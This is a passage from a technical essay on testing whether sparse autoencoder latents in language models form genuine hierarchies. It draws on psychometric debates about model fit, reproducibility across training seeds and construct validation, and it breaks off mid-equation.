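These rivals fit equally well, but usually one model fits better than another. A better fit alone doesn't show that a model is right, though psychologists for years accepted the bifactor model on that basis. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, reviewed 56 comparisons of bifactor models with correlated-factors models, which have group factors that correlate freely and no general factor. The bifactor model fit better in 95% of them.

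Simulations can test whether a better fit identifies the right model, because the researcher knows which model generated the data. In *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, Murray and Johnson (2013) simulated three data sets of 500 people from a higher-order model based on 21 real cognitive tests. One set followed the model exactly, and the higher-order and bifactor models fitted it equally well by the usual indices. The other two contained small disturbances, such as a test with a loading of 0.2 on a second group factor (a cross-loading) or a correlation of 0.1 between the unexplained parts of two tests' scores. The bifactor model fitted both of these sets better, though their underlying structure was still higher-order.

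In the earlier example of nine tests, the first two verbal tests correlate at 0.56. Suppose they also share some vocabulary, which raises their correlation to 0.61. The ratio that the higher-order model holds constant is now 1.45 inside the verbal group but still 1.33 outside it, so that model no longer fits. The bifactor model still fits exactly if its specific verbal loadings change from 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36 to about 0.54, 0.47 and 0.32. These three loadings can be adjusted to match any small change in the three correlations within the group.

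Murray and Johnson simulated only one data set for each condition, so chance could have affected their results. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015), in *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models*, drew 1,000 samples for each combination of true model, sample size (200 or 800) and number of tests (10 or 12), without adding disturbances. One of their measures, the CFI, compares a model's misfit with that of a model without any correlations and adjusts for the number of free parameters. With 12 tests and a true higher-order model, all three models tied on the CFI in about half of the samples. When a single model had the best CFI, it was the bifactor model 57% of the time and the true model 18% of the time.

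The bias was not universal. When the data came from correlated factors, the true model was among the best by the CFI in 86–99% of samples. A stricter index does not simply cure the problem either. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = misfit + number of free parameters × ln(sample size)

and the lowest value wins. With 12 tests, it always recognised a true higher-order model. But when the true model was bifactor, it still chose the higher-order model in 99% of the small samples and 91% of the large ones.

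Greene and colleagues varied the disturbances systematically. They simulated 11 psychiatric measures from three correlated factors in 180 conditions, with 500 samples per condition and between 500 and 40,000 people per sample. Each data set had at most one disturbance. When the disturbance was a cross-loading and the measures were continuous, the average values of the CFI and three similar indices were better for the bifactor model than for the true model in about two-thirds of comparisons and tied in the rest.

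BIC did much better, but it still chose the bifactor model in the largest samples when the cross-loading was moderate or strong. Its penalty for the bifactor model's eight extra parameters is 8 times the log of the sample size, which rises only from about 55 points with 1,000 people to 85 with 40,000. The misfit that the cross-loading causes in the simpler model grows in proportion to the sample size, so it becomes 40 times as large over the same range. Collecting more data therefore makes BIC more likely to choose the bifactor model wrongly. Testing the models on new people would not help, because the cross-loading is present in them too.

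### Measuring how much a model can fit

A model's tendency to fit whatever data it meets is called its fitting propensity. Counting free parameters measures this only roughly, because the arrangement of the parameters also matters. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, measured it directly. They generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 tests, sampled evenly from all possible ones, and fitted several models to each. The table gives the share of matrices on which the misfit stayed below a fixed threshold:

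| Model | Free parameters | Matrices fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Bifactor, three group factors | 48 | 41.7% |
| Bifactor, four group factors | 48 | 35.0% |
| Bifactor, five group factors | 48 | 29.6% |
| Bifactor, one test with only a general loading | 47 | 31.4% |
| Two exploratory factors, almost all loadings free | 47 | 43.5% |

A bifactor model with fewer group factors is more flexible because its groups are larger. Group factors can only explain correlations between tests in the same group. Of the 120 pairs of tests, 35 are in the same group when there are three groups, and 18 when there are five. A researcher who uses fit to decide the number of groups may therefore choose too few.

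The threshold is arbitrary, and about half of the matrices fitted none of the first three models, so these results don't show that a bifactor model can fit any data. But it fitted surprisingly many matrices for a model that is supposed to test a theory. These included 680 that the exploratory model did not fit, which repeated a finding by Bonifay and Cai in 2017. Two models can also be equally flexible overall but suit different data. In another comparison, a correlated-factors model and a variant of the bifactor model fitted about equally many matrices, but each fitted 8–10% that the other did not.

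### The defence of fit, and what can separate the models

Bader and Moshagen (2022) defended the indices. They fitted common factor models to three million random matrices and concluded that the bifactor model's advantage came from its number of parameters, which the usual indices already adjust for. Bonifay and colleagues object that this study never compared models with equal numbers of parameters, so it could not isolate the effect of how the parameters are arranged.

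Bader and Moshagen also argued that the indices in Greene's simulations were not biased, because they favored the model closest to the data. In *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality* (2022), Greene, Eaton and colleagues concede that the bifactor model was closer, but reply that reproducing the data is different from recovering the structure behind them. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* adds that such distortion should be expected in general, not only with the bifactor model. Bader and Moshagen seem right about the indices, which detected that the simple model was wrong about the cross-loading. But it is a mistake to treat the bifactor model's better fit than a slightly wrong rival as evidence for a general factor.

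A higher-order model requires certain tetrads to be zero, while a bifactor model leaves them free. *When and why the second-order and bifactor models are distinguishable* (Mansolf and Reise, 2017) shows that the two models can be told apart only to the extent that the data violate this requirement. A true bifactor structure can therefore be recognised only if the ratio of general to specific loadings varies within groups. A violation doesn't prove that the structure is bifactor, because an omitted cross-loading or correlated residual also causes one.

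The extent of the violation helps distinguish these explanations. In the vocabulary example, one pair of tests causes the whole violation. If the verbal group had a fourth test, the constraint would hold again for the other three once the first was left out. In a bifactor structure with uneven ratios throughout, those three would still violate it.

Leaving tests out also checks whether the general factor is stable. Greene and colleagues cite a study by Watts and colleagues (2020) that removed one of 15 psychiatric measures at a time from a bifactor model. The correlations between the resulting general factors ranged from about −0.9 to 0.9. Researchers can run the same check on a parent latent they have defined by its children. If removing "terrier" changes what "dog" represents, the parent is unstable.

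### Flat sets, trees, graphs and curves

For features, the possible structures include more than different kinds of hierarchy. Each makes a different prediction about how similar two concepts are:

| Form | What determines the similarity of two concepts |
|---|---|
| Flat set | Nothing: it is the same for every pair |
| Tree | The closest ancestor that they share |
| Graph with several parents per child | The sum of the contributions of all the parents that they share |
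| Manifold | The distance between their positions on a line, ring or curved surface |

Contracts, price lists and laboratory reports form a graph in which u, v and w are the parents. A graph with a separate parent for every pair can reproduce any table of positive similarities, as long as the similarities are not too large.

A manifold here is a smooth shape of few dimensions on which the values of a concept lie. Bhalla and colleagues found such shapes representing years, temperatures, colours and days of the week in layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained five types of SAE on the layer. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, most of which responded to one stretch of it, although a few latents could in principle span the space that contains a curve and be active together along all of it. Among the latents for years, some responded to a particular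 decade, and others responded to a particular final digit and so were active once every ten years.

It would be easy to mistake these latents for a hierarchy with "the 1980s" above "1984". Suppose that similarity between years really depends only on the distance between them, and falls by a fifth with each year:

| Pair of years | True similarity | Best tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 and 1989 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
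| 1990 and 1991 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1989 and 1990 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1988 and 1990 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1989 and 1991 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 1988 and 1991 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The tree that groups these years by decade explains 42% of the variation in similarity, while a flat set explains none, so a researcher who compared only those two would report a hierarchy. But 1989 and 1990 are as similar as any other neighbouring pair even though the tree puts them on different branches, which is evidence against a hierarchy.

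Measures of co-activation can show which latents belong together without showing what structure they form. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperatures, and tried to sort the nine into their groups. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, which is much the same as activation coverage, separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity failed. The test was small, but it warns against clustering latents by direction alone. Latents that cover separate stretches of a curve have strongly negative couplings because they are seldom active together, and so do latents for mutually exclusive dog breeds under one parent. Latents on a curve are ordered, however, so each may overlap with its neighbours but not with distant latents, while siblings in a tree have no such order.

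### Choosing between the forms

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, show one way to make this choice. Their program considers several forms, including separate clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids, and searches for the best structure of each form. It assumes that things close together in the structure have similar properties. A structure scores higher if it makes the observed properties more probable, and lower if it has more nodes. The program chose a tree for animals and a ring for colours. The tree had to score higher than the other forms, whereas a hierarchical clustering program always returns a tree.

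A comparison for features could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the concepts before looking at any tree, and include some that the hierarchy's supporters would expect to fit and that played no part in finding it.
2. Make a table of similarities between the concepts. Use the model's average activations for each concept, because an SAE may have broken up a curve. If the claim is about implication, analyse the on-off patterns of the latents instead.
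3. Fit all four forms, and give each the same opportunity to search for its best arrangement.
4. Score the forms on new documents, which penalises those that have fitted noise.
5. Leave out one concept at a time. Place it in each structure using half of its similarities, and predict the other half. This is the test that statutes would pass or fail.
6. Fit each form to many random correlation matrices with the same eigenvalues as the real one, which keeps the overall strength of the correlations but scrambles their pattern. Report how often the form fits these as well as it fits the real table.

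Testing the forms on new documents is not enough, because an accidental but stable link between two concepts will appear there too, and the most flexible form will benefit from it again. Fitting each form to random matrices shows how much of its success comes from flexibility. For example, a graph that explains 90% of the variation in the real matrix and 85% in a typical random one is less impressive than a tree that explains 70% and 20%.

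The choice of random data affects this result. Bonifay and colleagues deliberately sampled from all possible correlation matrices, including implausible ones, while Bader and Moshagen used a narrower range. Matching the eigenvalues is a compromise, and the comparison is worth repeating with another kind of random data to see whether the ranking of the forms changes.

There is no reason to expect one form to best describe a whole dictionary. In the same layer, dog breeds may form a tree and years a curve, while coloured shapes are better described by a graph in which each has two parents. It makes more sense to compare the forms separately for each family of features, and to claim a hierarchy only for the families that a tree describes best.

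## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, sizes and texts

Even if a tree describes a family of features better than any other structure, retraining the SAE can produce a different tree. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different dictionaries that fit the activations about equally well. A link that appears in only one of these dictionaries is poor evidence about the network.

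Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Two such SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents.

Shared latents were identified with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions almost never reach this threshold.

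Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Being easy to interpret is therefore little reason to expect a latent to reappear in another run.

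The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the dictionaries grew. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with just 15 latents five times, and on average 93.3% of the latents matched between runs. The lower overlap in larger dictionaries is a problem for hierarchies, because a deep tree needs a large dictionary.

### How often a latent comes back

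With many runs, one can estimate a probability for each latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

reappearance probability = (other SAEs with a latent at a similarity of 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75, much higher than the 30% for Llama, but the model and dictionary were smaller, and the comparison used only decoder directions.

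The average includes both stable and unstable latents. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

Removing the stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and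 similar constructions.

This gives some reason to expect parent latents to be stable, since they should respond to many different words. But child latents are rarer, and rare latents are more often unstable, so the lowest branches of a tree are probably the first to change.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run lie mostly in a subspace that accounts for other runs' unstable latents almost as well as for the first run's, so these latents are not simply noise. The runs seem to divide the same subspace in different ways. To test whether this could cause instability, the team planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

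The experiment shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make latents unstable, although the paper doesn't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. GPT-2's subspace is much less restrictive than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the model's 768, and even a random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. The experiment is still a reason to check whether the span of a parent and its children recurs when the individual latents don't, as with the pure and mixed "labrador" directions that fit the same data.

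The same team then trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents collapsed. Reappearance therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores may not do. The collapse also shows that the training procedure doesn't produce recurring latents from arbitrary activations, but it doesn't rule out distortions that occur only when the network has learned features, such as the merging of "fork" and "knife".

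### Latents that change with dictionary size

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, using a method they call stitching. They inserted a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error means the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, while an increase means the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

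Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that resembled nothing in the SAE half its size, including one for "make sure" whose nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. Other latents resembled several smaller-SAE latents at once, which suggests that they combine latents rather than splitting one. A bigger dictionary adds, splits and combines latents, and only the splits look like branches of a tree. The team concluded that no single size gives a complete list of basic features.

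Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. The two results are compatible because they compare SAEs in opposite directions. The 70% that persist would make up only about 2% of the latents in the largest SAE.

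Peng and colleagues also found that a parent latent can disappear at one SAE size and reappear at a larger one. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent fired instead. In much larger SAEs, a latent for the whole "a" group appeared again. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. A parent that is missing at one size may therefore reflect the sparsity setting, so a repeat should vary both size and sparsity.

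### What this does to a tree

A link can survive in another run only if both of its latents reappear. If each latent reappears independently with probability 0.75, a link survives with probability 0.75² = 0.56, and a path through three levels with probability 0.75³ = 0.42. Independence is a convenient assumption, though. Both figures can be as high as 0.75 if parents and children disappear together, but fall to 0.50 and 0.25 if no two latents on a path ever disappear in the same run. Each figure is an upper limit on the survival rate under its assumption, because the reappearing latents must also pass the coverage threshold again.

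Links are lost in groups, because when a parent with 20 children fails to reappear, all 20 links disappear too. Since latents tend to be either stable or unstable, some links will recur in nearly every run and others in almost none. If 52% of latents are stable, and stability is unrelated between parents and children, about 27% of links (0.52²) join two stable latents.

Similar numbers of nodes and levels across seeds don't show that the same links recur. The most elaborate CLIP graph of Grandien and colleagues had 3,341 latents and 6,170 links, averaged over three runs. Imagine a second graph with exactly the same latents and number of links, but with the links placed at random. The two would be expected to share

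6,170² / (3,341 × 3,340) ≈ 3.4 links

Graph sizes would agree perfectly across repeats because they depend heavily on the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the coverage threshold, which a repeat usually keeps fixed.

### Matching latents and comparing links

Comparing trees requires matching their latents, but two runs can have matching parent and child latents without having the same link between them. In the earlier network, an animal appears in 10% of inputs and a dog in 3%. One run might learn the latents {animal, dog} and another {animal, animal + dog}. The parents have a similarity of 1 and the children 0.71, so both pairs pass the usual threshold of 0.7. But the parent's coverage of the child is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

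Activations reveal the problem only partly. The two child latents are active on exactly the same inputs. The on-off patterns of the two parents correlate at 0.82, which most people would also accept as a match. One has to compare the link itself:

1. Run both SAEs on the same held-out inputs. Pair the latents by decoder direction, and record the similarity and the correlation between activations for each pair.
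2. For each SAE, list every ancestor of every latent, not just the links in the drawing. If the second run has learned "mammal", a direct link from "animal" to "dog" may have become a path through it.
3. Look up each ancestor and descendant from the first run in the second, and sort the results as in the table below.
4. Repeat the count after shuffling the pairing among latents with similar firing rates. This gives the number of links that would recur by chance.

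| In the second run | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both latents, with a direct link | The link recurs |
| Both latents, joined by a longer path | The relation recurs with an extra level |
| Both latents, with no path | The link fails, perhaps through absorption |
| Both latents, with parent and child reversed | The runs contradict each other |
| One latent or both missing | The link doesn't recur, and its subspace is worth checking |

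It also helps to report the coverage in both runs. A link that falls from 0.91 to 0.89 has failed a 90% threshold without changing much, whereas one that falls from 0.99 to 0.10 needs an explanation.

One-to-one pairing handles splits badly, because a parent that has split into three latents can have only one partner. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can match one latent to several. They give each latent a mass equal to its share of the SAE's total squared activation, then look for the way to move one dictionary's mass onto the other that minimizes the overall difference in activity between matched latents.

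In SAEs for a very small model trained on children's stories, a latent for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its mass to a single latent in another run, but that mass made up only 55% of the receiving latent's total. The second latent may well be broader than the first, but one-to-one pairing could have recorded the two as a simple match.

Two latents can also match in direction or activations without doing the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore suggests reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output when each latent is removed, as well as how many have similar directions.

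One could also build a single tree from latents that recur across SAEs, instead of comparing many trees. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents became less stable during that training, so one would need to check their links again.

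### Other texts, layers and models

Psychologists face a related question when they give the same tests to different groups, such as two age groups or the speakers of two languages. They ask for measurement invariance, which means that the same structure holds in each group. Suppose that scores in each group follow the earlier equation for a factor F with loading λ, plus a constant τ:

x = τ + λF + u

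Here τ is the expected score when F is zero. The weakest form of invariance requires the same tests to load on the same factors in every group. A stricter form also requires λ to be equal in all groups. An even stricter form requires τ to be equal too, so that two people with the same F have the same expected score whichever group they belong to.

None of these forms requires the correlations between tests to be equal, because one group may vary more in F than another. Correlations between features can also differ when the hierarchy is the same. In the earlier example, "dog" was active on 10% of inputs and "corgi" on 1%, and their correlation was 0.30. In a collection of texts about pets, where the figures might be 50% and 5%, their correlation would be 0.23. In both cases, "dog" is active whenever "corgi" is, so the test should measure coverage, always alongside the parent's firing rate,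 and should not require equal correlations.

One way to change the texts is to keep the SAE fixed and measure its links on new inputs, which tests whether the links depend on the original inputs. For example, CLIP's "asheville" latent seemed to have moons, plants and birds as children only because they appeared in the pictures that activated it. Those links should weaken in photographs where these things rarely appear together, while "hen" should stay under "chicken".

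Retraining the SAE on new texts is a harder test, because the latents can change as well. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal components matched in at most 15% of cases and usually in almost none. Similarity between the collections therefore doesn't fully explain the SAEs' agreement, but many latents still depended on the choice of text. Suvorikova and colleagues found that even with fixed SAEs, runs on the small story model agreed slightly less on stories about families than on stories about animals, though this difference did not appear consistently in larger models.

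Latents are more repeatable in some layers than in others. Gerasimov and colleagues classed 22% of the 16,384 latents in layer 4 of GPT-2 as unstable, but only 3% in layer 10. Stable latents were also much more likely to have a match in the next layer. But comparisons between layers need independent seeds. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public collection for the Gemma 2 models started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between layers in that collection may come from the shared seed.

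Each model has its own activation space, so researchers can't compare directions between models and have to match latents by their activity on the same texts instead. If the models divide text into tokens differently, it makes sense to compare activity over whole words or documents.

A failure to replicate means different things depending on what changed. If a link disappears with a new seed while the network and texts stay the same, the link depended on the training run that produced the features. If it disappears on new texts, the claim may still hold for texts like the old ones. If another model lacks the link, the first model may still have it, and only the claim that networks in general share it has failed.

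### A repeatable tree can still be wrong

Psychologists separate reliability, whether a measurement gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Links that recur across runs are evidence of reliability, but they don't establish validity, because a bias shared by every run would produce the same mistake each time.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues for different SAE types on layer 7 of GPT-2 show why it would be unwise to choose an SAE by its stability alone:

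| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on total strength (L1) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per latent | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The standard SAE is by far the most stable, but it explains less of the variance than the others. Its L1 penalty also encourages absorption, so the "animal" latent could fail to activate on dogs in every run, and every run would then produce the same tree, without a link that the network has. Among the TopK SAEs, those with the fewest active latents are the most stable, but sparser SAEs also tend to absorb more. The false "cutlery" parent would be just as repeatable, because it comes from the best solution to a Matryoshka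 objective whose prefix is too small.

It is uncertain which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found L1-trained SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites another study that found the reverse. The results may differ because the SAEs in the two studies had different numbers of latents that never became active.

Training runs can appear to agree only because they started from the same directions. Archetypal SAEs, which build each direction as a weighted average of typical activations, had a reputation for unusual stability, but every run in the original comparison began with identical decoder directions. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance between the runs' directions fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They recommend plotting this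 distance throughout training. If it starts at zero and stays there, nobody has tested whether independent runs converge.

A training rule can also create agreement by imposing an order. The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues extends the Matryoshka design by treating every latent as the end of its own prefix, which gives each a fixed place in the sequence. In Gemma 2 2B, the order of matched latents correlated at almost 0.8 between runs. Their directions agreed better than those of Matryoshka SAEs only early in the dictionary, and agreed less on average. Since general concepts are usually more common than specific ones, an order that favours common features will tend to put parents before children in every run. This consistency is little evidence that the network itself arranges them that way, and Wang and colleagues warn that a wrongly chosen order can suppress equally valid dictionaries.

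When ordered SAEs were trained from the same seed on two different text collections, the order of their latents agreed almost perfectly and their directions had an average similarity of 0.8, probably because the later latents had barely moved from their starting values.

Planted features let researchers measure reliability (similarity between runs) separately from validity (similarity to the true features). Wang and colleagues planted 100 features in 80 dimensions, some much more common than others. The directions learned by ordinary SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 between runs but only 0.48 with the planted features. Ordered SAEs scored 0.66 and 0.81, but the planted features had a true order by frequency, and ordered SAEs are built on the assumption that such an order exists.

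## Seeking agreement between independent methods

Researchers have to compare a result with those of other methods to catch a mistake that every training run repeats, preferably methods that would go wrong in different ways. Psychologists worked out the logic of such comparisons in the 1950s, because nobody can check an anxiety questionnaire by observing anxiety directly.

### A concept and its network of laws

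Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. They then suppose that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should be related to social class and career aims, so it becomes an unlikely explanation of the scores.

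Anxiety is a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have but that nobody observes directly. Cronbach and Meehl argue that its meaning comes from a network of laws connecting it to observations and to other constructs. A test has construct validity to the degree that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. Predictions that the scores will be unrelated to something count as much as predictions that they will be related.

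If a latent labelled "animal" represents animals, it should have high coverage of "dog". It should also respond to animals that were absent from the texts in which researchers found it, and to animal words in other languages that the model knows. It should not respond more strongly just because the words are rare or the prose is formal. A label based on the latent's strongest examples predicts none of this until someone writes down which results would count against it. Cronbach and Meehl, who had seen many tests defended with plausible stories, wrote, "Rationalization is not construct validation." Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed their advice since.

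If two tests of the same construct correlate less than expected, the problem may lie in either test or in the construct itself, and the low correlation doesn't show which. For example, Chanin's team had to switch off latents to establish that the SAE, not the probe, was wrong about the S in "short".

### Separating the concept from the method

Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They define reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring the same thing, and validity as agreement between very different ways, with a continuum between the two. Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is near the reliability end.

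Campbell and Fiske argue that every score reflects both a concept and the method used to measure it. They discuss a study of people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers, and see no evidence in it of a general attitude to authority. The interviews alone might have suggested one, with attitudes to fathers and bosses beneath it, because those two correlated at 0.64. But attitudes to fathers and peers correlated at 0.65, and peers have no authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of traits, the correlations between father and boss were only 0.19 and 0.08. The checklist was unreliable, which lowers such correlations, but the two methods still correlated at 0.40 on attitudes to fathers.

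The same design works for features. Take two parent concepts, "medicine" and "chemistry", and 200 narrower concepts. Aspirin belongs to both parents, surgeons and acids to one each, and violins to neither. The SAE method scores each narrower concept by the parent latent's coverage of the concept's own latent. The probe method trains a classifier for each parent on texts that people have labelled, and scores each narrower concept by the classifier's average output on texts about it. Correlating the scores across the 200 concepts might give this multitrait-multimethod matrix:

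| | Medicine, SAE | Chemistry, SAE | Medicine, probe | Chemistry, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, SAE | (0.90) | | | |
| Chemistry, SAE | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Medicine, probe | 0.55 | 0.34 | (0.92) | |
| Chemistry, probe | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.92) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how well each method agrees with itself after retraining. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

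1. The same concept should correlate across methods, and well above zero. Here it does, at 0.55.
2. That correlation should exceed the one between different concepts measured by different methods. It does, since 0.55 is more than 0.34.
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different concepts measured by the same method. It doesn't, because 0.55 is less than 0.60.
4. The pattern of relations among the concepts should be the same whichever methods one uses. With two concepts there is only one relation, so this needs a larger matrix.

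If each score is a sum of unrelated parts, the method accounts for more of the variance than the concept does, even though an agreement of 0.55 would look respectable by itself. The part common to all four scores accounts for 0.34 of the variance, the method adds 0.60 − 0.34 = 0.26, and the concept adds only 0.55 − 0.34 = 0.21. In an SAE this could happen because a child that occurs in texts with many active latents gets higher coverage from every parent. The matrix cannot show whether the common 0.34 reflects a real overlap between medicine and chemistry or something that distorts both methods, such as word frequency.

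In a hierarchy, a genuine parent should correlate with its own child, so the comparison concepts for the second and third requirements should come from other branches. The fourth requirement matters most, because a hierarchy is a claim about the pattern of relations between concepts. For example, if the SAE places "pharmacology" nearer to "surgery" than to "metallurgy", the probes should too.

### Which methods are independent enough

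Two methods that share an assumption will also share the errors it causes. For a tree that comes from an SAE, the main candidates for comparison differ a good deal in what they share with it:

| Second method | Shared with the SAE | Errors that it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Same SAE type, new seed | Everything except the starting weights | Accidents of one training run |
| Another SAE type | Activations, and the assumption that they are sparse sums of directions | Quirks of one objective |
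| Probes trained on human labels | Activations, and the assumption that concepts are directions | Effects of sparsity, such as absorption |
| Similarities between average activations | Activations | Effects of the dictionary |
| The model's own answers | The network | Effects of how researchers read the activations |

If we replaced the probes in the example with a second type of SAE, agreement might rise from 0.55 to 0.80. That would be weak evidence that the hierarchy is real, since most SAE types are trained to keep few latents active and can absorb the same parents.

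The way researchers set up a method can also make it less independent. The probe in *Tree SAE* learns to recognise the tokens that activate the child latent, so it inherits that latent's mistakes. A more independent probe needs human labels, and texts that the SAE was not trained on.

### Comparison with human taxonomies

WordNet, which supplied the categories for Park's right-angle test, is the obvious outside standard. People compiled it without looking at any network, so a match with it is useful evidence. If an SAE places hundreds of latents under the parents WordNet gives them, and shuffled links match far less often, the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

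This evidence becomes circular when a language model writes the labels. Suppose the model names each latent after reading the texts that activate it most, and a researcher then looks up the names in WordNet. The labelling model has already learned that dogs and whales are mammals. If it sees the children's names before naming the parent, it may well write "mammal" even for a latent that responds to visits to the zoo. The names would then match WordNet because of what the labelling model had learned, whether or not the hierarchy is real.

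Labelling each latent separately, in random order, reduces this problem. A better method skips the labels and measures how well each latent detects categories that people have assigned to texts or pictures. This method is still biased if the inputs come from the taxonomy. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, takes its categories from WordNet, so a tree built on ImageNet has little room to differ from WordNet.

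An overall match score can also obscure which levels of the hierarchy agree. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a vision model trained to tell apart 8 broad classes with one trained on 1,000. The 8-class model came closer to human judgements of similarity for over 80% of 1,854 kinds of object. If 8 broad classes are enough for a better match, a high score for a whole tree may be weak evidence that its lower branches match, so researchers should score each level separately.

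A mismatch, on the other hand, may reflect something real in the model. CLIP groups swimming pools with billiards, which no sensible taxonomy does, probably because the captions it was trained on use "pool" for both. If so, the grouping should be absent from DINOv2, which was trained without text, and the caption "pool" should match pictures of billiard tables better than "swimming bath" does. If both predictions hold, the mismatch is a real property of CLIP.

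Cronbach and Meehl describe how a test can come to be trusted more than the standard first used to validate it. The first intelligence tests earned trust by agreeing with teachers' judgements. Later, when a child scored 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists looked for what had misled the teachers. Agreement can also be suspiciously close. An intelligence-test question that correlated at 0.95 with age in a primary school would measure little besides age. Similarly, a tree that reproduced WordNet exactly, including its oddities, would suggest that the procedure had used information from WordNet.

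### The order in which a network learns

Training provides another kind of evidence, because a hierarchy may affect what a network learns first. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) study a linear network with two layers of weights. It learns to predict the properties of things, for example that a canary can move and fly.

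The theory splits the table of things and properties into independent distinctions, such as animals versus plants. Each has a singular value s, which measures how strong it is in the data. Starting from small random weights, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

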